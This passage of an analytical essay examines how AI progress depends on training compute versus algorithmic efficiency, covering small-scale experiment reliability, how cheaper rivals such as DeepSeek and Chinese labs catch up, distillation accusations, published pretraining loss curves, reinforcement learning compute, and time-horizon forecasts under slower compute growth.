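| Hit | Muon | 35% faster than AdamW | Works in models of up to about a trillion parameters, after repairs; size of gain unknown |
| Hit | Transformer | Clearly better than an LSTM | Advantage grows with compute |
| Mostly a hit | Choosing between text collections | Ranking at 150 million parameters | About 80% of pairs in the same order at 1 billion |
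| False alarm | Sophia | Developers claimed twice AdamW's speed | No significant gain below 0.5 billion parameters, even before any scaling up |
| False alarm | Evolved Transformer | Better than the ordinary transformer | Advantage disappeared |
| Miss | Weight decay in Muon | Harmful in the speedrun | Better final loss at 800 million parameters |
| Miss | MaMMUT | Worse than CLIP | Better from between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP |
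| Miss | Unfiltered web text | Worst of six options | Best of six at the highest compute tested |

We can't calculate a success rate from a table like this, because researchers are more likely to write about methods that worked than about ones that failed. Methods that later appear in famous models also get far more attention, so it is easier to trace Muon back to its first small experiments than to find the hundreds of speedrun ideas that were abandoned. This makes small experiments look more reliable than they are. Secrecy could have the opposite effect, since closed laboratories have good reason to hide their most valuable successes.

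Misses, the good methods that small experiments reject, are the hardest errors to count because hardly anyone will pay to try a method at large scale after it does badly at small scale. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this problem in DataDecide by training 1-billion-parameter models on all 25 collections, including the ones that had looked bad. A laboratory that wanted to know how many good methods it was throwing away would likewise have to run some of its larger tests on methods that had failed the small ones.

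## Whether cheaper rivals catch up or overtake

Once a method works in a large model, developers with less compute usually adopt it too, and their systems improve. Whether they then overtake the leader depends on how the leader uses the same method.

### Access and performance

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of better efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance. If we plot performance against spending, an efficiency gain produces both effects at once, because moving the whole curve left (the access effect) also moves it up (the performance effect).

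In their model, hardware turns a developer's spending i into a compute budget, f_h(i), and algorithms turn that budget into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who all benefit equally from such improvements. The large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual, and by then the large investor is well past it.

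If a method triples efficiency for everyone, a developer with 10^24 FLOP remains a hundredfold behind one with 10^26. If efficiency tripled every year, the smaller developer would match the larger one's original result after a little over four years. To match the larger developer's latest result, it would need a hundredfold efficiency advantage that the larger one didn't share.

The other possibility is that returns flatten. Under the scaling law used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the loss gap between these two developers is about 0.10, and each shared tripling of efficiency reduces it by 16 per cent, so four triplings would halve it. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where better performance stops being useful. For example, a voice-controlled device that has to recognise a fixed list of commands gains nothing from learning rare words.

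The leader's advantage grows if it also spends more or keeps its methods private. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data but almost nothing about GPT-4's. Followers gain if a leader releases its model's parameters, or if somebody steals them. Pilz and colleagues treated paid access as a way for developers to keep control of their models, but a customer can use a model's answers to train a rival model.

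### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

The training compute needed to match an old result on popular benchmarks seems to fall much faster than threefold a year. In late 2025 an analyst writing on the forum LessWrong estimated the rate from models released since 2023, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that averaged ten tests. For each of a series of scores, the analyst took the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the fall in compute. A weighted average of these lines gave a fall of about 60-fold a year, while the median line gave 16-fold.

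If the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, a developer with 10^24 FLOP could match what had taken 10^26 within 14 months. At 16-fold a year, it would take about 20 months. But the rates for individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year.

A commenter objected that inefficient models were driving the result, particularly Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for weaker methods, so the models that came next looked very efficient by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, compared with 3.3 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week later and scored about as well on the index. Treating that gap as progress would wrongly imply that training became about ten times as efficient in a week.

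But when the analyst removed both models, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong, but still thought the rate was too high. Developers increasingly train with benchmarks in mind, and part of reasoning models' scores comes from inference compute. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used nearly the same method and found a median of about tenfold.

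A rate of tenfold or more is compatible with the roughly threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining, because followers can also improve training after pretraining and learn from stronger models. The pretraining figure excludes both gains. For example, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that an update using later training raised DeepSeek's V4 Flash model from 40 to 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of the larger V4 Pro at 44.

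On some tasks catching up is much slower. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable score at each pretraining budget, taking most of their data from a leaderboard that has since closed. They also tested about 2,400 further open-weight models released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. Except in hard mathematics, the original estimates were still higher than the best new results almost everywhere. A tenfold efficiency gain should have been visible over a year, so this test is better evidence of a stable ceiling than their comparisons between neighbouring three-month periods.

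The difference between tasks also appears in comparisons of models by size. The best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on hard mathematics, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Larger models kept a clear lead on MMLU-Pro.

A small model can still take a lot of compute to train, though. Training 13 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the newer models by compute instead, the gains in mathematics came mainly at large budgets, and small budgets showed little sign of improvement. A cheaper rival should therefore find it easier to match the leader in mathematics than in general knowledge, but may still need a fairly large training run.

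### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. Much of the attention went to a training cost of $5.6 million, which DeepSeek calculated in its V3 technical report by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

The $5.6 million covers V3's pretraining, its adaptation to longer passages and its fine-tuning. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and R1's reinforcement learning. Because it is a rental price, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid to build its computing clusters.

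The figure is plausible for what it covers. Epoch AI estimates that V3's training took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6.3 million at the speed and price used earlier. If final training runs made up the same share of research spending at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's total research and development compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. That is less than 1% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, though OpenAI's spending also covered many other projects.

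V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and an updated version from March 2025 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability index, which is a large access effect over two years. R1, including the compute for V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 139.3. Grok 3, released a month later, used nearly 90 times as much training compute and scored 138.7. R1's long reasoning probably helped, and the margin is too small to mean much, but the similar scores show that a large enough advantage in method can make up for a huge gap in training compute.

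R1 never held the overall record, because OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.7 in December 2024, according to Epoch AI. More importantly, OpenAI had released the first o1 models in September, so DeepSeek's researchers knew before they finished R1 that training a model to reason at length worked. They still had to figure out how to do it, and once they published their method, others could use it.

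### Chinese developers in 2026

Chinese developers have continued to follow American ones closely. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led Epoch AI's index came from the United States, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. This percentage is hard to interpret because a small difference in score can take months to close.

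Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the top than most rivals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But with 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, so it is a poor example of doing without scale.

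The compute gap is much larger than the gap in performance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

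At 30 per cent of peak speed, Horinger could repeat V3's training in less than two days, but repeating GPT-6 Astra's would take about 15 months, longer than the practical limit of about nine months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

Chinese developers can use more compute than a single site holds. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Smuggled chips probably made up around a third of China's total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and that those chips were vital to training K3.

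Even so, shared methods alone can't easily explain why Chinese developers lag by only about seven months. If everyone's methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to match the leader's current model. Chinese developers must have gained from something else, whether better private methods, flattening returns or distillation.

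### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials say distillation explains much of it. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security argues from these disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

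The accusations became more serious during the year. The White House joined in, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign so far, which it said ran from April 22 to June 5, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and said, in an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

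The agencies also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its $5.6 million training cost, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. "Understate" can mean different things here, since DeepSeek could have reported its own chip-hours accurately while also benefiting from outputs that had cost another company far more to make possible.

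The rival explanation is that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that these developers had found ways to cut the complexity of the transformer's attention calculations by a factor of about ten. Much of this work is public because DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models and describe their methods. Moonshot also did real engineering when it repaired Muon.

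Both explanations are probably partly right. Even at 5,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to only about 0.5 per cent of the text used to pretrain Kimi K2, so they can't have replaced pretraining. But they could have been very valuable afterwards, when a model learns to reason and use tools, because a good worked answer is much more useful for that than an average web page.

DeepSeek's own estimate may be the most informative. According to Parekh's summary, its researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best US models, and that the gap could widen to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. If so, distillation keeps them roughly three to six months closer. That is a large share of the benefit of following, but even without it Chinese developers would be much closer than one would expect from their compute.

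We may soon see whether they are right. OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. But on November 19 the US government also began restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in several other countries, so if the gap grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from losing access to model outputs and how much from losing access to chips.

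Many customers don't need a cheaper rival to match the best models. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that recent Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of US models. The US models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks.

### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Magic's claim is closer to what a low-compute breakthrough would look like. In September 2026, Magic reported that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (the model before fine-tuning) with about 50 times less compute. V4 Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took nearly 10^25 FLOP. Magic's model would have needed about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $0.5 million.

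Magic compared the models' loss in bits per byte on text it had kept out of training. The text included its own code and code it had bought from other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any document that shared a 96-character passage with the training data. It also extracted the papers' text with different software than it had used for the training data, so that its model couldn't benefit from having learned the first program's quirks. Another company, Fireworks, checked the rival models' results.

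| Held-out text | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48-fold | 31-fold | 47-fold |
| Research papers | 45-fold | 41-fold | 35-fold |
| Mathematics solutions | 127-fold | 58-fold | 15-fold |

The saving depends a lot on the text. Kimi K3 wrote the mathematics solutions, so those results partly measure how well each model predicts another model's style. Among the research papers, the saving against V4 Pro was 120-fold in computer science but 21-fold in mathematics. Magic wants to build the best model for coding and AI research, and gives less priority to subjects such as local news. A developer who wanted a model good at everything would probably get a smaller saving.

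This test excludes closed models because it requires the probability a base model assigns to each token, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't make their base models available. Magic cites figures suggesting that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. If those gains carried over to its tests, Magic's advantage would be about 12- to 23-fold over K3 and 9- to 18-fold over Muse Spark.

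Magic then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and beat every publicly available open base model it tested. That is a record in its class, but not overall. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 900 times as much compute as this larger run. Even if OpenAI's methods were no better than DeepSeek's, a 50-fold saving would leave Magic about 19-fold behind in effective compute. Magic would also have to train its base model further to turn it into a finished system.

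Magic's result seems to depend less than R1's did on a more expensive predecessor. The company attributes it to tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Small gains can compound into a reduction this large, since 30 independent changes that each cut compute by 12 per cent would together cut it about 50-fold. But many of the field's ideas come from larger developers, and recent web data contains a lot of text generated by stronger models, so no new developer starts entirely from scratch.

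### Cheaper training runs that took the record

The clearest cases of a model overtaking a rival despite using less training compute come from developers that had plenty of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth as much as Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147.4. Both compute estimates are speculative, but an error of several-fold wouldn't change which model used more.

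OpenAI could take the lead with a smaller final training run partly because it had spent so much on experiments and earlier models. The same is probably true of Anthropic's 2026 models.

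## How much of recent frontier progress came from compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have both advanced the frontier with models that used far less training compute than the largest models of the time, so compute can't account for all recent progress. Measuring its share requires data that laboratories normally keep secret. In late 2026 both companies published the pretraining losses of successive models, which helps, but neither disclosed how much compute was used to train each one.

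### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data. He wants developers to track how well these models predict, and published OpenAI's record as a first step. The record covers 13 base models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its internal code kept out of training.

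GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability that the models typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to over 45 per cent. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, which fits Branwen's argument that the last small reductions in loss matter most, although later training presumably helped with the mathematics too.

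Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came in a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

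The comparison makes 2026 look more unusual than it was, because loss didn't fall steadily before then. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. That flat stretch needs explaining as much as the recent fall does. From 2022 to late 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, so the 2026 rate is roughly three times the average.

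### Why loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI stopped scaling up pretraining in about 2024 and started again two years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, calls this "the null hypothesis to beat". On this account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements in the meantime, and its supply of chips kept growing. Once OpenAI had solved the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, it could apply the accumulated research all at once and then quickly train several larger models.

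The timing fits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-5.5 came at the end of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. gw dates GPT-5.5 to around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, and estimates that five or six months passed between that model and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for one or two more of them.

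It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the research and how much from the larger runs. GPT-5.5 was supposed to reflect two years of research, but by Mowshowitz's reading it only got back to about the same score as GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from a year earlier, in early 2025. Most of the fall came after GPT-5.5, which suggests that larger runs were important. But GPT-5.5 may have used much less compute than GPT-4.5, in which case the research had already improved efficiency.

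AI systems may also have speeded up the research itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's research and development accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which

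rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI triples the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If experiment compute also triples, progress becomes three times as fast. Someone who ignored the extra compute would credit AI with the whole threefold speedup.

The contributions of compute and better methods are hard to separate fully, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments that use compute. An efficiency gain can therefore depend on compute even if the final training run is no larger than before.

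Both estimates are for Anthropic, and neither shows that AI assistance caused the bend in OpenAI's curve. AI assistance has probably grown gradually, so a restart of large training runs better explains a sudden change. But with so few models, a gradual acceleration could easily look sudden. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate after OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare chips, AI-assisted research will become a more likely explanation.

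### Could the measurement be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the losses for it. If a new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token becomes harder to predict, and loss per token can rise even though the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose the new tokenizer used 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code. A loss of 0.90 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old tokenizer. An uncorrected change could therefore make the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o look flatter than it was. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

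Ord also objected that the test uses code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on it, so a model could improve a lot on this test without becoming much better at predicting other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), checked this with 19 open-weight reasoning models, measuring the loss of their base models on code, web text and a mixture of other data. The three measures were strongly correlated, and it made little difference which one he used to predict a model's capability. That weakens the objection, though OpenAI may have changed its training data more than these developers did.

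Other changes in training could also distort the figures. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden words, instead of just predicting the next token. They also give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its log-perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z.

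None of these problems seems likely to have produced the whole fall. Anthropic used different models and different test data, and its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

### Why loss can't separate compute from efficiency

Even a perfect measurement of loss wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from compute. If better methods save the same proportion of compute at every budget, we can write the scaling law as

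L = E + a(kC)^(−b)

where C is training compute and k is efficiency compared with some older method. Loss depends only on the product kC, the effective compute. A developer who trains with ten times the compute gets the same loss as one who makes training ten times as efficient.

We can't easily work out even the product, because nobody knows the floor, E. Suppose b is 0.1 and loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80:

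| Assumed floor | Removable loss before | Removable loss after | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 18-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 58-fold |

With a floor of 0.5, for example, the 18-fold increase could come from a run 18 times as large, or from one six times as large with methods three times as efficient.

OpenAI's plot doesn't show how much compute was used to train each model. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would love to see it with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If all the models lay on one smooth scaling curve, compute alone could explain the improvement. If newer models lay below the curve through the older ones, the horizontal distance between the two curves would show how much compute the newer methods saved.

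Such a plot would still leave some doubt, since each model differs from the last in many ways. A better test is to train models with old and new recipes using equal compute, as Patel and Han did with public recipes up to 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same with their own recipes, and probably already have many of the results from experiments they ran to choose what to scale up.

Separating the contributions of compute and algorithms would require measurements at more than one compute budget. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that when a method's benefit grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on how you measure it. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute and adopts a method that reduces the compute needed twofold at the old budget and fourfold at the new one.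 Effective compute grows 400-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for 88 per cent of that growth if we credit the method with its saving at the old budget, and 77 per cent if we use its saving at the new one. Both answers are correct, because part of the gain requires the method and the compute together. Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress every few months, when budgets have changed little, and he asks them to publish the results.

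We can make only a rough estimate from public figures. GPT-6 Astra took about 14 times as much training compute as GPT-5, released a little over a year earlier. If OpenAI's methods became about three times as efficient each year, the increase in training compute accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the growth in effective compute. This estimate could easily be wrong by a lot, because GPT-5's run was unusually small for its time, both compute figures include reinforcement learning, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast its methods improved. But it suggests that larger runs were a major part of OpenAI's progress in 2026.

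### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. It starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's capability index (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

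Each company measured loss on its own code, so we can compare how their losses changed but not whose model is better. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference supports the idea that the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve came partly from restarting after a pause. Something may also have sped up both companies, such as AI-assisted research or a larger supply of chips.

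On the same day, McCandlish said that people overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, IT之家 reported. He said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, not only from more compute, and that some of this year's models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP. He still called compute an important foundation for AI research, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms.

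Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so any 2026 model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used at most about three times as much. If Anthropic's methods also became three times as efficient each year, the added compute accounts for at most about half of the growth in effective compute since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and less for models that used well under 10^26 FLOP, so McCandlish's account looks right for these models.

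Anthropic's very best models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov names the Mythos and Fable models as candidates, and probably Opus 5.5, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. Distillation from larger models may also have helped the smaller ones.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the company's usual trend because of more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

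DeepMind's explanation doesn't contradict McCandlish's. He was describing progress across a year of Claude models, while DeepMind was explaining why one model did better than expected. The companies may also have chosen to use their chips differently. But neither has published figures that would let outsiders check its explanation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming efficient.

### What pretraining loss misses

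Some of the largest recent gains hardly appear in pretraining loss at all. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan's reply, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for four OpenAI models:

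| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger base model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length, scored ten points more than GPT-4o, whereas o3 scored 22 points more with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's successive Sonnet models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, also improved, though by less, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

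Pretraining may still have mattered. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge, and later training as letting it use that knowledge. If so, the same reinforcement learning might have improved GPT-4.5 more than GPT-4o, and the combined gain from more pretraining and reinforcement learning would be larger than the sum of their separate gains.

These figures may explain why general capability didn't speed up when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR expected a similar acceleration in its own capability index and in Epoch AI's, but neither shows one. Three METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason through a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at this while loss was flat, and mainly through pretraining afterward. Overall progress could therefore have stayed fairly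 steady while its source changed. Nobody has tested this explanation yet.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight models to estimate roughly how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release. That is about 52 per cent of the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

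Perhaps half of the progress in open-weight models came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models. Distillation after pretraining may have raised the open-weight models' scores without changing the loss of their base models. The leading developers have no stronger rival's model to distill, but they can spend much more on reinforcement learning.

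### How much compute reinforcement learning took

Gains that don't appear in pretraining loss can still come from compute. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of it because the model has to make many attempts at each problem to produce successful ones that can be rewarded. The finished model also uses more inference compute when it reasons at length.

These contributions are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began scaling inference compute, using reinforcement learning more heavily and training models to produce reasoning tokens within the same few months of 2024. Three of the four measures it examined show progress speeding up around that time. The fourth, which does not, is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that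 reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like these, which would mean that its benefits are uneven.

Developers may have needed fairly little compute for the early gains. By Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek, all the training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 added perhaps a fifth to V3's compute, though this is very approximate because the estimates are rounded.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute seems to have risen quickly. In 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* guessed that the compute for reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5. The laboratories have not recently disclosed the current share.

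The comment also argued that this catching-up would speed up progress only once. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute. A developer can easily increase reinforcement learning from one unit to ten within an existing budget, because this adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once reinforcement learning has reached 100 units, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 and requires a much larger supply of chips.

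If this is right, each laboratory's progress should speed up when it first scales reinforcement learning, then continue steadily at the faster pace. The public data fit that pattern quite well. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this speedup came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

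OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to explain it. Many people attribute Anthropic's similar, later acceleration to agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason later than OpenAI did. The dates of both accelerations are uncertain because the data are sparse, and AI assistance could have added to the effect. But if reinforcement learning was the main cause, a good part of what looks like faster research at Anthropic came from applying a known method with much more compute.

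## Whether progress would continue if compute stopped growing

Compute and methods have long improved together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how much progress depends on growing compute. Holding compute fixed for several years would be a more direct test, but nobody has tried it. People have instead modeled how research works, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume produces new methods.

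### A forecast for slower growth

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

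Their model starts with

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of current methods. Efficiency improves through research:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute, and λ measures how strongly increasing it speeds up research. A positive β means that each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The most important assumption is that E is the only input to research, so more or better researchers, human or AI, make no difference in this model.

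Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues then add two observations, that time horizons and OpenAI's research and development compute have both grown at roughly constant rates. They also assume that training and experiment compute grow together. It follows that F was a power law over this period, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ, and that

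growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

The exact proportionality is derived, but the dependence on compute is mostly assumed. The assumptions are that the time horizon can rise only through more training compute or greater efficiency, and that efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing too.

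Whitfill and colleagues tested whether F is a power law, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within families, or 95 per cent after an adjustment for how well each model divided its compute between size and data. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The test also did not examine whether research depends only on compute.

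The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because agents have further to go when the slowdown begins. The dates may be too late, since the forecast predates the rapid progress of 2026.

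### What the model implies for a complete stop

The same equations can be used for a complete stop. If E is fixed, efficiency after t years is

A(t) / A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

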